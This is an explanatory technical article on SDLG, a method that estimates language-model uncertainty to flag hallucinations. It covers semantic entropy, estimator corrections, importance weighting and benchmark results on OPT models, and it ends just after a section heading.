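# Semantically Diverse Language Generation (SDLG) for estimating language-model uncertainty

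## Semantic entropy and the difficulty of estimating it

Semantically Diverse Language Generation (SDLG) estimates how uncertain a large language model is about an answer it has just generated, in order to flag likely hallucinations (fluent text that is not factual). SDLG replaces words in the initial answer with others that are likely to change its meaning, and has the model finish each altered version. The initial answer is suspect if the finished versions differ on the facts, but if they consistently keep the original meaning, the model's uncertainty about it is low.

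Lukas Aichberger, Kajetan Schweighofer, Mykyta Ielanskyi and Sepp Hochreiter developed SDLG at Johannes Kepler University Linz. *How Many Opinions Does Your LLM Have?* (2024) introduced it at a workshop of the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. A fuller preprint titled *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (2024) followed that June. The main conference later accepted the paper as *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2025).

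The three abstracts all present the link between hallucination and uncertainty as a suggestion, but they differ in how strongly they word it. In the workshop paper hallucinations "result from" predictive uncertainty, in the preprint they "stem from" it, and in the conference version uncertainty is only "one of the main causes". The last wording is the safest, because the authors had already acknowledged in an appendix to the preprint that some errors occur without uncertainty, and a detector that measures uncertainty cannot catch those.

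### From word probabilities to meanings

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole answer $y = (y_1, \ldots, y_T)$ is the product of these:

$$p(y \mid x, w) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, w)$$

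Here $w$ stands for the model's parameters. Every factor is at most one, so a long answer gets a tiny probability even when the model has little doubt about any single word. Researchers therefore often replace the product with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, a step known as length normalisation:

$$\bar{p}(y \mid x, w) = p(y \mid x, w)^{1/T}$$

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) interprets length normalisation as an assumption that expected uncertainty does not depend on sentence length, and notes that it has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification. Normalised values also no longer behave like probabilities. In one example from Aichberger and colleagues, a model gave three phrasings of the claim that the Declaration of Independence was signed on July 4, 1776. Their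 normalised values were 0.793, 0.665 and 0.544, which add up to about 2. Such values have to be rescaled before they can be used in a formula that requires probabilities.

Shannon entropy, $-\sum p \log p$, is the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. When computed over answers as strings of tokens, it treats paraphrases as different answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates this with a model asked for the capital of France. Suppose the model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over strings is 0.94 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A model that split the same probabilities between Paris, Rome and London would also have an entropy of 0.94, although it is clearly more uncertain about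 the answer. Merging the two Paris answers lowers the first model's entropy to 0.33 and leaves the second's at 0.94.

Merging answers requires a way to test whether they mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues used a natural language inference (NLI) model, a smaller network that predicts whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Two answers go into the same semantic cluster if each entails the other. The model is given the question along with each answer, because an answer such as "Paris" isn't a full statement on its own. Sameness of meaning is transitive, so a new answer needs to be compared with only one member of each existing cluster. To check the model's accuracy, they labelled 300 generated answers by hand. The model was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages.

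Requiring entailment in both directions is sometimes too strict. "1 October 1998" entails "1998", but not the other way round. Farquhar and colleagues report this pair among the answers to a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The clustering separated them, which made a sound answer look like a probable error. SDLG inherits this problem, along with the assumption that every answer belongs to exactly one cluster, which Aichberger and colleagues admit may be overly strict.

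Once the clusters exist, the probability of a meaning is the total probability of all the ways to express it, and semantic entropy is the entropy of that distribution:

$$p(c \mid x, w) = \sum_{y \in c} p(y \mid x, w), \qquad H = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x, w)\,\log p(c \mid x, w)$$

### Which uncertainty this is

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy without placing it in a wider theory of uncertainty. Aichberger and colleagues derived it from an existing account of uncertainty in classifiers. The training data $\mathcal{D}$ do not settle the model's parameters completely. Other settings $\tilde{w}$ would also fit, each with some posterior probability. The total uncertainty of the given model is then the average cross-entropy between its distribution over meanings and the distributions of these alternatives, and it splits into two parts:

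$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{w}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(p_w;\, p_{\tilde{w}})\big] = \underbrace{H(p_w)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{w}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_w \,\|\, p_{\tilde{w}})\big]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is semantic entropy, the spread of the given model's own outputs. The epistemic part reflects doubt about which parameters are right. It averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, over the alternative parameters. Nobody has a good way to compute that average for models with billions of parameters, so SDLG estimates only the aleatoric part.

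In this framework, "aleatoric" uncertainty covers any spread in a single model's answers, whatever the cause. Elsewhere the term often refers only to ambiguity in the data, which no extra knowledge would remove. Under the broader definition, a model that spreads its answers over five dates because it never learned the right one has high aleatoric uncertainty. Semantic entropy can therefore reflect a model's lack of knowledge.

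There is decent evidence that the spread of meanings tracks error. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, a family of open models. On TriviaQA, the answers had 3.89 distinct meanings on average for questions the model got wrong, and 1.89 for questions it got right. On CoQA, the figures were 1.77 and 1.27. But a model can still be wrong when the spread is low, or right when it is high.

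If a model's training text repeats a misconception often enough, the model will give the same wrong answer every time. The answers then form a single cluster, so the entropy is zero. Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge in Appendix A of the preprint that their method may rate a false answer as certain if the model's knowledge contains the same error. The epistemic term would not obviously help either, because other parameter settings that fit the same flawed data could well repeat the mistake. Farquhar and colleagues deal with this problem by targeting only what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in the sense that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model might name the protein variant KRAS G12C (correct) on one run and G12D (incorrect) on the next. Semantic entropy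 can detect this kind of error, but not consistent errors from bad training data.

The opposite failure occurs when a question has several right answers. In *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, Park and Cho give the example of asking a model to name one way to measure the Hubble constant, the present expansion rate of the universe. Good answers include the distance ladder, which relies on Cepheid stars and supernovae, and the time delay between several images of a lensed quasar. A well-informed model that alternates between these answers has high semantic entropy even though it has no gap in its knowledge. Asking for a method that uses quasars would remove much of the variation in its answers.

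Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, give the example of the question "What is a date?", which could refer to a calendar day, a fruit or a romantic appointment. They imagine one model whose varied answers are all adequate and another whose equally varied answers are not. Both get the maximum semantic entropy. A third imaginary model mostly repeats one nonsensical answer, and semantic entropy rates it as fairly certain. Ilia and Aziz propose measuring the share of sampled answers that a separate judge finds adequate. This handles all three cases, but it requires a judgement about correctness, which semantic entropy was meant to avoid. Semantic entropy is most reliable when a question has one right answer and the model's mistakes are arbitrary.

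### Two formulas for the same sample

Even where semantic entropy applies, computing it exactly is infeasible, because a vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^T$ possible answers of length $T$. The standard approach is to estimate it by multinomial sampling, which draws each next token at random according to the model's probabilities until the answer ends, then starts again for the next answer. A temperature setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities beforehand. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results on TriviaQA at a temperature of 0.5, since higher values made the answers more varied but less accurate. Ten answers per question is typical, because each one requires a full generation.

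The NLI model then sorts the ten answers into $M$ clusters, and a formula has to turn these into a number. The original estimator is

$$\hat{H}_{\text{orig}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p(c_m \mid x, w)$$

Kuhn and colleagues printed this in their paper and described it as unbiased. Averaging minus log probability in this way is legitimate if every term is a fresh random draw of a cluster, because likely clusters then come up more often and so receive more weight. But the sum runs over the list of clusters found, and each enters once, however common it is. Aichberger and colleagues identified the mismatch after inspecting the code, and put in its place the corrected estimator, which weights each cluster by its probability:

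$$\hat{H}_{\text{corr}} = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(c_m \mid x, w)\,\log p(c_m \mid x, w)$$

A small synthetic example in the paper's appendix illustrates the difference. It has four possible sequences, with probabilities 0.15, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.45. The first two share one meaning and the last two share another, so the meaning clusters have probabilities 0.25 and 0.75. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 1.386 and 0.288.

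- Weighting by probability gives 0.25 × 1.386 + 0.75 × 0.288 = 0.562 nats, the true entropy.
- Equal averaging gives (1.386 + 0.288) / 2 = 0.837 nats.

The second figure cannot be an entropy, because the entropy of two clusters is at most $\log 2$, or 0.693. If the clusters had probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the true entropy would be 0.056, but equal averaging would give 2.31. For two clusters whose probabilities add up to one, equal averaging gives its lowest value at an even split, where the entropy is highest. A hallucination detector ranks answers by certainty, so a formula that can reverse the order is worse than one that only overestimates the entropy. In Aichberger and colleagues' experiments, changing the formula improved the detection of wrong answers with ordinary sampling, without SDLG.

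Both formulas still need values for the cluster probabilities, and Aichberger and colleagues built the synthetic case to compare two ways of estimating them. One is to count the share of draws that land in each cluster, and the other is to add up the model's probabilities for the distinct sequences drawn. Suppose three draws produce the 0.45 sequence twice and the 0.10 sequence once. Counting gives the two meanings 0.67 and 0.33. Adding gives 0.45 and 0.10, or 0.82 and 0.18 after rescaling. The true values are 0.75 and 0.25, so counting underestimates the first meaning and the rescaled sum overestimates it. Once all four sequences have appeared, adding gives the exact answer, while the counts continue to fluctuate. Over 200 simulated runs, adding was more biased with few samples, but its variance fell much faster. The paper uses adding for both SDLG and the multinomial baseline.

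The SDLG paper also rescales the weights in front of the logarithm but leaves the probabilities inside it unscaled, which improved results for all the semantic-entropy methods. If $Z$ is the total of the unscaled values, this amounts to adding $-\log Z$ to the entropy, so a sample that has captured little of the model's probability gets a higher score. This seems sensible for an uncertainty score, but the result is no longer strictly an entropy, and the justification given for the change is empirical.

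In June 2024, the same month as the SDLG preprint, the Oxford group behind semantic entropy (Farquhar, Kuhn, Gal and colleagues) independently published a similar correction, which rescales the cluster probabilities and uses them as weights. They also added a "discrete" version based only on counts, for models that do not expose their probabilities. A reported comparison with "semantic entropy" may therefore use any of several formulas.

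### Meanings that never turn up

The corrected estimator sums only over clusters that the sample contains. Ten independent draws miss a meaning of probability 0.05 with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60% of the time. If the only other meaning has probability 0.95, the true entropy is about 0.20 nats, but the estimate is zero whenever the sample misses the rarer meaning. Bringing the chance of a miss below 5% would take 59 draws.

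In the Declaration of Independence example, multinomial sampling produced five answers, all versions of July 4, which the benchmark marks as wrong. Judged by these samples alone, the model appears confident in a wrong answer. SDLG, however, got the same model to produce "August 2, 1776", with a length-normalised probability of 0.656, against 0.793 for the initial answer. Over a sentence of roughly a dozen tokens, that gap makes the August version about a tenth as probable, which is low enough to miss in five draws but too high to ignore. An entropy estimate of zero can therefore mean either that the model puts nearly all its probability on one meaning or that the sample missed the alternatives.

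Rare outcomes contribute more to entropy than their probability suggests, because the negative logarithm of a small probability is large. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) gives a simulated case in which a sample contained only 141 of 1,000 possible outcomes. The 859 missing outcomes had a combined probability of under 5% but accounted for most of the underestimate of entropy. For language models, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues found in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) that count-based estimates of semantic entropy tend to be too low at typical sample sizes. Under a simple model in which the frequency of a meaning falls with its rank, they expect ten samples to miss at least one meaning if there are more than four.

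No formula removes this error completely. *SENECA* (2026), a paper on entropy estimation from small samples, notes that discrete entropy has no unbiased estimator in general. But McCabe and colleagues reduced the error with a technique from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen from the number they have seen exactly once. With ten samples, their adjusted estimate had a lower mean squared error than the plain count in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. The reference value was itself estimated from 100 samples, so it too may have missed some meanings. Their method estimates how much is missing without changing the sampling, whereas SDLG changes which answers the model generates so that rarer meanings are more likely to appear, and then has to correct the weights for that change.

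## How SDLG builds and weights alternative answers

SDLG builds every alternative from the initial answer. Aichberger and colleagues generated theirs with beam search, which keeps the most probable partial answers at each step (five in their experiments) and returns the best finished one. SDLG then chooses a token to change and a replacement. An answer of twelve tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000 allow about 600,000 such pairs, far too many for the language model to generate an answer from each, so SDLG ranks the pairs by three scores, two from the NLI model and one from the language model.

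### Scoring the replacements

The NLI model receives the initial answer $y'$ twice, as both of the texts it has to compare. Any text entails itself, so the model gives entailment a high probability. SDLG nevertheless computes the loss for the opposite verdict:

$$L = -\log P(\text{contradiction} \mid y', y')$$

The NLI model represents each token $y_i$ as a vector $z_i$, called an embedding. The gradient $\nabla_{z_i} L$ is the direction in which a small change to $z_i$ would raise the loss fastest. A small change in the opposite direction lowers the loss, which makes "contradiction" more probable. One forward and one backward pass through the NLI model give the gradients for all tokens.

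The **attribution score** estimates how much the meaning depends on each token of the initial answer:

$$A_i = \lVert z_i \odot \nabla_{z_i} L \rVert_2$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the two vectors, and the double bars denote the length of the result. In the sentence "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "proposed" with "introduced" or "postulated" keeps the meaning, but replacing "Einstein" changes it, so "Einstein" should get the higher score. The formula is one of several ways to measure a token's influence, and Aichberger and colleagues suggest that others might work better.

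The **substitution score** estimates whether a particular replacement $v_j$, with embedding $z_j$, would push the meaning towards a contradiction:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{(z_i - z_j) \cdot \nabla_{z_i} L}{\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert_2 \, \lVert \nabla_{z_i} L \rVert_2}$$

To a first approximation, replacing $y_i$ with $v_j$ changes the loss by $(z_j - z_i) \cdot \nabla_{z_i} L$. The numerator is the negative of this change, so a positive score means that the replacement should lower the loss and make a contradiction more likely. The denominator divides out the lengths of the vectors, so the score is a cosine between −1 and 1.

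As an invented two-dimensional example, let $z_i = (1, 2)$ and let the gradient be $(0.5, -1)$. The attribution score is the length of $(0.5, -2)$, or about 2.06. A replacement at $(0, 3)$ has a substitution score of 0.95 and should lower the loss by 1.5. One at $(2, 1)$ has a score of −0.95 and should raise the loss by 1.5.

The cosine ignores how far apart the two embeddings are, so a near-synonym that lies slightly in the right direction can score as well as a word with a very different meaning. This may matter little in practice, since Aichberger and colleagues got comparable results with the plain dot product, which takes distance into account. A more basic limitation is that a gradient describes the effect of small changes to an embedding, and replacing a word can change it a lot, so the predicted change of meaning may not appear. This wastes a generation but doesn't create a false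 disagreement, because the NLI model compares the finished answers again when sorting them into semantic clusters.

The **importance score** is the probability that the language model itself gives to the replacement, given the question $x$ and the part of the answer that comes before it:

$$I_{ij} = p(v_j \mid y'_{<i}, x, w)$$

Without the importance score, SDLG would favour words that contradict the original but make no sense in context. This score differs from the importance weight that SDLG later attaches to a finished answer, although the two have the same value.

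### From the ranking to new answers

SDLG averages the three scores with equal weight and ranks the pairs by the result. Aichberger and colleagues found the performance "quite robust" to other weightings. But the importance score lies between 0 and 1, the substitution score lies between −1 and 1, and the attribution score has no upper limit, so the effect of averaging depends on how large the attribution scores are. Averaging also lets a high score offset a low one, so an improbable word can still rank well if it would change the meaning strongly.

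Two restrictions shorten the list. SDLG replaces only tokens that begin a word, because replacing a later part of a word often produces gibberish. It also ignores replacements that the language model gives a probability below 0.001. Aichberger and colleagues introduced this cut-off to save computation, reasoning that such tokens would get a very low importance score anyway. At most 1,000 tokens can reach the threshold at any position, because the probabilities add up to one.

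For each new answer, the algorithm goes through the same steps:

1. Take the next pair in the ranking, consisting of a position $i$ and a replacement $v_j$.
2. Keep the initial answer up to position $i$ and discard everything from there on.
3. Insert $v_j$.
4. Let the language model write the rest with its usual sampling strategy.

SDLG discards the old ending because the model wrote it to follow the old word. Keeping the beginning saves computation because the model doesn't have to generate it again. The new answers don't depend on each other, so the model can generate them in parallel. However, SDLG looks only for differences from the initial answer. Two replacements can lead to the same new meaning, and the ranking does nothing to discourage this. Park and Cho criticise SDLG for this and add that its diversity depends on the quality of the initial answer. Aichberger and colleagues had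 themselves proposed future work that would take all earlier answers into account.

Computing the scores also requires matching each candidate token in the language model with its counterpart in the NLI model, because the substitution score uses the NLI model's embeddings and the importance score uses the language model's probabilities. This was easy in the original experiments, where the NLI model (DeBERTa) and the OPT language models had the same vocabulary. For other pairs, Aichberger and colleagues propose learning a linear map between the two embedding spaces, a technique developed for matching words across languages. The map has to be differentiable so that gradients can pass through it.

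Park and Cho used a simpler method when they reimplemented SDLG. For OPT as well as Llama 3, they turned each of the language model's tokens back into text and split that text again with DeBERTa's own tokeniser. They suspected that this simplification had weakened SDLG in one of their comparisons. A poor result for SDLG with a new language model may therefore partly reflect how the researchers connected the two vocabularies.

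### Changing an answer and letting the model respond

Aichberger and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the question "Who proposed the theory of relativity?" and the initial answer "Albert Einstein did." SDLG replaces "Einstein" with "Schweitzer", and the model continues from "Albert Schweitzer". A model that is uncertain about the answer might produce "Albert Schweitzer proposed the theory of relativity," while one that reliably gives the correct answer might produce "Albert Schweitzer didn't, but Albert Einstein did."

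Only the first continuation is evidence of uncertainty, because the second returns to the original claim even though SDLG pushed the model away from it. SDLG needs finished answers because we can't tell which way the sentence will go from the probability of "Schweitzer" after "Albert". Aichberger and colleagues call the procedure a stress test of the model.

The clustering could still misjudge the second continuation. It entails "Albert Einstein did", but the reverse is less clear because the short answer makes no claim about Schweitzer. A strict test of entailment in both directions might put the two in separate clusters and count a correction as a disagreement. The first continuation can also be misleading, because even a well-informed model may complete the sentence in the most natural way after "Albert Schweitzer". This matters less if the model would almost never have written "Schweitzer"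 by itself, since the continuation's weight should then be tiny.

Samples from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, show both how well the search finds different answers and why those answers need weights. In the Declaration of Independence example, multinomial sampling gave only July 4, while SDLG's five alternatives gave August 2, July 2, July 8, July 9 and September 17. To get August 2, SDLG only had to change "July" to "August", and the model then generated the "2".

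Another question is what happens in real life if you walk into a wardrobe. The initial answer was that you walk into a wardrobe, which the benchmark counts as correct. In SDLG's alternatives, the person walks into another room or a bedroom, or arrives in Narnia. Two more were that nothing would happen and that walking into a wardrobe would not transport anyone to Narnia. Multinomial sampling produced less varied answers, with "You walk into a wardrobe" three times out of five, although it also produced Narnia once.

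SDLG looks for different meanings whether or not the model is uncertain, so it will vary correct answers too. Counting meanings would make the Declaration and wardrobe cases look the same, with up to six each. The length-normalised probabilities that Aichberger and colleagues list beside the answers don't separate the cases either, ranging from 0.517 to 0.793 for the Declaration and from 0.472 to 0.649 for the wardrobe. If each answer counts as its own meaning and the values are rescaled to add up to one, the entropies are 1.78 and 1.79 nats, and the maximum for six meanings is 1.79. On this rough calculation, the correct answer looks at least as uncertain as the wrong one.

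The search also sometimes fails to find a new meaning. When asked whether the US senator Ted Cruz has a secret identity, the model correctly answered "I have no comment." SDLG's alternatives included "I prefer not to comment" and "I do not have a comment", alongside "Yes" and "I have a secret identity". Their length-normalised probabilities were all below 0.34, compared with 0.725 for the initial answer, so the model's probabilities clearly favour the initial answer here.

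### Importance sampling and SDLG's weight

Importance sampling is the standard way to correct for drawing from the wrong distribution on purpose. The answers come from a proposal distribution $q$, which produces the interesting cases more often than the target distribution $p$ would. Each draw then counts in proportion to its importance weight, $p/q$. For the probability of a semantic cluster $c$, the estimate from $N$ draws is

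$$p(c \mid x, w) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\{y^n \in c\}\, \frac{p(y^n \mid x, w)}{q(y^n \mid x, w)}, \qquad y^n \sim q$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals one if the answer belongs to the cluster and zero otherwise.

Suppose a meaning has probability 0.05 under the model, but the proposal produces it half the time. Each draw of that meaning gets the weight 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, and each draw of anything else gets 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. About five of every ten draws will have the rare meaning, and together they contribute 5 × 0.1 / 10 = 0.05, which matches its probability under the model.

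Importance sampling works only if the proposal can produce everything that has substantial probability under the target, and the choice of proposal matters a great deal. Owen (2018) notes in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo* that the method can make an intractable problem easy but can also give an estimate with infinite variance.

To find the weight for SDLG, Aichberger and colleagues need the probability that the procedure produces a given answer $y$. They begin by averaging over every initial answer $y'$ that the model might have given:

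$$q(y \mid x, w) = \sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x, w)\, p(y \mid y', x, w)$$

The last factor is the probability that SDLG turns $y'$ into $y$. It is zero unless the two answers agree up to the position $t$ of the replacement. At that position SDLG inserts its chosen token with certainty, so this step contributes a factor of one. The model then writes the rest as usual. If only one position $t$ has to be considered, the result is

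$$q(y \mid x, w) = p(y_{<t} \mid x, w)\; p(y_{>t} \mid y_{\le t}, x, w) = \frac{p(y \mid x, w)}{p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, w)}$$

This is the ordinary probability of the answer with one factor missing, the probability of the token that SDLG forced. Dividing $p$ by $q$ leaves exactly that factor:

$$\frac{p(y \mid x, w)}{q(y \mid x, w)} = p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, w)$$

The importance weight of an alternative is the probability the model gave the replacement, which is also the replacement's importance score. Suppose that after "signed on" the model gives "July" a probability of 0.95 and "August" 0.05. SDLG forces "August" once, and the resulting answer gets a weight of 0.05. If the July and August answers counted equally, the entropy would be 0.69 nats, but with weights of 0.95 and 0.05 it is 0.20. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, it would be 0.67. The weighted entropy can therefore distinguish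 a confident model from an unsure one even when SDLG finds the same alternatives for both.

### How far the derivation holds

The same finished answer could arise in several ways. "August 2, 1776" might come from changing the month in an initial answer that began with July, or from changing the day in "August 4, 1776". The full proposal is a sum over all such routes, but the derivation keeps only the route SDLG actually took, through a single position $t$. It assumes that SDLG would have chosen the same position whatever the rest of the initial answer looked like. But the scores depend on the whole initial answer, including the part after the replacement, so a different ending could have led to a different choice. Aichberger and colleagues call this "a strong assumption" in the paper's appendix and say it needs further investigation.

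Comparing the derivation with the experiments raises another difficulty. The derivation averages over initial answers drawn at random from the model, whereas the experiments use one fixed answer from beam search. The text before the replacement is then no longer a random draw, and its probability doesn't cancel. For a fixed initial answer, a chosen position and a chosen replacement, the ratio of target to proposal is

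$$p(y'_{<t} \mid x, w) \times p(y_t \mid y'_{<t}, x, w)$$

SDLG's weight contains only the second factor. In another invented example, two replacements each have a token probability of 0.1, but one comes early, after text with a probability of 0.9, and the other comes late, after text with a probability of 0.2. SDLG gives both a weight of 0.1. The probability that the model follows the initial answer up to that point and then makes the replacement is 0.09 for the early one and 0.02 for the late one, so SDLG overweights the late replacement by a factor of 4.5 relative to the early one. Two replacements at the same position share the missing factor, so their relative weights are correct. In the Declaration example, the changes fall on the month and on the day just after it, so the distortion should be small as long as the model strongly prefers "July".

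Successive alternatives also come from different pairs in the ranking, whereas the formula describes repeated draws from one proposal. Each pair fixes its replacement token, so it can never produce an answer with a different token in that position, including the initial answer. Proper importance weights average to one over many draws, but SDLG's weights are probabilities, so they average to less than one unless the replacement was certain to begin with. This rules out the infinite variance that Owen mentions, but it also means that each alternative represents only one branch of the possible answers. SDLG is perhaps easier to justify as a search that visits selected branches and weights each by roughly the probability of entering it. The weight is then a sensible approximation, but it lacks the usual guarantees of importance sampling.

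In practice, Aichberger and colleagues used an estimator that departs further from the simple formula. According to Appendix C, they sum the model's probabilities in each cluster "in addition to" the importance sampling. They justify the sum by treating the collected answers as a proposal distribution in which every answer is equally likely. They recommend it only when the collection includes answers with very high probability, because the estimate gets worse the more the collection differs from the model's distribution.

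The appendix doesn't show how the sum and the importance weight combine. The full probability of an answer already includes the probability of the replacement. If SDLG multiplied it by the weight as well, a token probability of 0.05 would count twice and shrink the answer's contribution by a factor of 400 instead of 20. Length normalisation has the opposite effect and makes the replacement's probability count too little. In a twelve-token answer, a token probability of 0.05 multiplies the normalised value by only $0.05^{1/12}$, or about 0.78. This is why the values for the Declaration and the wardrobe were so similar, and an extra weight would then restore some of the lost difference.

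The corrected estimator does not rescale the values inside the logarithm, so omitting a factor from all the weights shifts the score even when the relative weights stay the same. Park and Cho's diversity-steered sampler avoids part of this problem because it adjusts the token probabilities by a known amount at every step and can compute $q$ directly. Park and Cho then divide the weights by their sum and use the resulting cluster probabilities both inside and outside the logarithm.

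Aichberger and colleagues justify their proposal distribution mainly by reporting that sampling from it improves uncertainty estimation. Their two ablation studies cover the number of semantic clusters and the amount of computation. Neither removes the importance weights, so the improvement could come largely from the search for different meanings.

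## The original experiments against semantic entropy and other sampling methods

An uncertainty score is useful for catching hallucinations if wrong answers tend to get higher scores than correct ones. In the June 2024 preprint, Aichberger and colleagues tested this on three sets of questions:

- **TruthfulQA** has just over 800 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model answers from memory, in whole sentences.
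- **CoQA** supplied almost 8,000 questions about a passage that the model can read. The answers are short to medium in length.
- **TriviaQA** supplied about 8,000 trivia questions, which the model answers from memory in a few words.

The answers came from four OPT models with 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. Meta released OPT in 2022, and the models are far weaker than current ones. They were not trained to follow instructions, so the prompts for TruthfulQA and TriviaQA had to include worked examples. Aichberger and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that trends carry over between model families, but the preprint has no results for another family.

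Every method used ten outputs per question. The initial answer from beam search always counted as one of them, so SDLG added nine alternatives.

### How the experiments scored answers

Checking tens of thousands of answers by hand would take too long, so Aichberger and colleagues automatically compared each initial answer with the benchmark's reference answers, using three measures of similarity. Rouge-1 counts the words that two texts share, and Rouge-L measures the longest sequence of shared words in the same order, allowing gaps. BLEURT is a trained model that rates how close two texts are in meaning. They counted an answer as correct if its similarity reached a threshold, and tested ten thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0. The main results use Rouge-L with a threshold of 0.5.

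TruthfulQA lists false reference answers as well as true ones, and an answer's score is its similarity to the closest true reference minus its similarity to the closest false one. This can mark a correct answer as wrong when the two references share most of their words. Suppose the true reference is "The Declaration of Independence was signed on August 2, 1776" and the false one has "July 4" instead. An answer identical to the true reference has a similarity of 1.0 to it and 0.8 to the false one, because eight of the ten words match. The score is therefore 0.2, which counts as wrong at a threshold of 0.5.

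Given these labels, the experiments evaluate each uncertainty score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher score than a random correct one. If two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two correct ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the wrong answer has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the score tends to be higher for correct answers. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it shows how well a score separates wrong answers from correct ones but not where to set the cut-off for a warning.

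### The competing methods

Three of the baselines use token probabilities without grouping answers by meaning. Predictive entropy averages the negative log-probability of the sampled answers, and a second version also normalises by length. SAR (Shifting Attention to Relevance) gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning. It identifies them by removing one token at a time and using the NLI model to measure how much the meaning changes.

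The other methods estimate semantic entropy and differ in how they generate the answers. Multinomial sampling is the standard choice, and Aichberger and colleagues tested it with both the original and the corrected estimator. They also tried diverse beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and penalises them for sharing tokens. Nobody had proposed it for estimating uncertainty, but it is an obvious alternative to SDLG because it also pushes the answers to differ, though in wording rather than meaning.

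For each dataset, Aichberger and colleagues tried five temperatures for multinomial sampling, from 0.25 to 2, and three penalties for diverse beam search. SDLG needed no such tuning, which is a practical advantage because choosing a temperature this way requires questions with known answers, and the best setting for one kind of question may not suit another.

### A better formula and a better search

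The table gives the AUROC for SAR, the strongest token-based method overall, and for the four versions of semantic entropy. The last three columns use the corrected estimator.

| Dataset | OPT size | SAR | Multinomial, original estimator | Multinomial, corrected | Diverse beam search | SDLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 2.7b | 0.611 | 0.405 | 0.846 | 0.686 | 0.920 |
| | 6.7b | 0.555 | 0.512 | 0.781 | 0.637 | 0.881 |
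| | 13b | 0.775 | 0.453 | 0.896 | 0.819 | 0.956 |
| | 30b | 0.517 | 0.438 | 0.864 | 0.788 | 0.927 |
| CoQA | 2.7b | 0.733 | 0.717 | 0.744 | 0.697 | 0.744 |
| | 6.7b | 0.748 | 0.739 | 0.764 | 0.714 | 0.759 |
| | 13b | 0.747 | 0.743 | 0.758 | 0.720 | 0.760 |
| | 30b | 0.742 | 0.745 | 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.768 |
| TriviaQA | 2.7b | 0.785 | 0.781 | 0.804 | 0.808 | 0.809 |
| | 6.7b | 0.804 | 0.803 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.829 |
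| | 13b | 0.819 | 0.824 | 0.838 | 0.841 | 0.845 |
| | 30b | 0.815 | 0.817 | 0.831 | 0.837 | 0.840 |

With the smallest model on TruthfulQA, semantic entropy as Kuhn and colleagues implemented it has an AUROC of 0.405, and SDLG has 0.920. Most of that difference comes from correcting the estimator, which raises the AUROC to 0.846 with ordinary multinomial sampling. SDLG's search adds the remaining 0.074. In all twelve combinations of dataset and model, correcting the estimator brings a larger improvement than switching from multinomial sampling to SDLG.

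The original estimator scores below 0.5 for three of the four models on TruthfulQA, so it tends to rate correct answers as more uncertain than incorrect ones. This fits the earlier point that weighting clusters equally can reverse the order of certainty. But reversing the ranking would only raise 0.405 to 0.595, so the formula also loses information that the same samples contain.

When both methods use the corrected estimator, SDLG leads multinomial sampling by 0.06 to 0.10 on TruthfulQA and by 0.005 to 0.009 on TriviaQA. The two roughly tie on CoQA, where SDLG is slightly behind with the 6.7-billion-parameter model. Aichberger and colleagues nevertheless wrote in the preprint's abstract that SDLG "consistently outperforms existing methods", and they kept the phrase in the conference version. In this table, that is true of the methods as other researchers had published them, all of which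 SDLG beats in every row. But SDLG doesn't consistently beat multinomial sampling with the corrected estimator, which the same paper introduced, and that comparison is fairer for judging the search.

The preprint's tables have no error bars, which makes SDLG's small leads on TriviaQA hard to interpret, but the leads are probably real. With 8,000 questions, half of them answered correctly, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.005. The error in the difference between two methods should be smaller, because both are evaluated on the same answers. SDLG is also ahead with all four models.

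Diverse beam search does slightly better than multinomial sampling on TriviaQA and much worse on TruthfulQA. Answer length may explain this. When an answer is just a name, changing a word usually changes the answer, but many of the words in a full sentence can change while its claim stays the same. SDLG's use of the NLI model should help most with full sentences, where its lead is largest.

### Why TruthfulQA gives such high values

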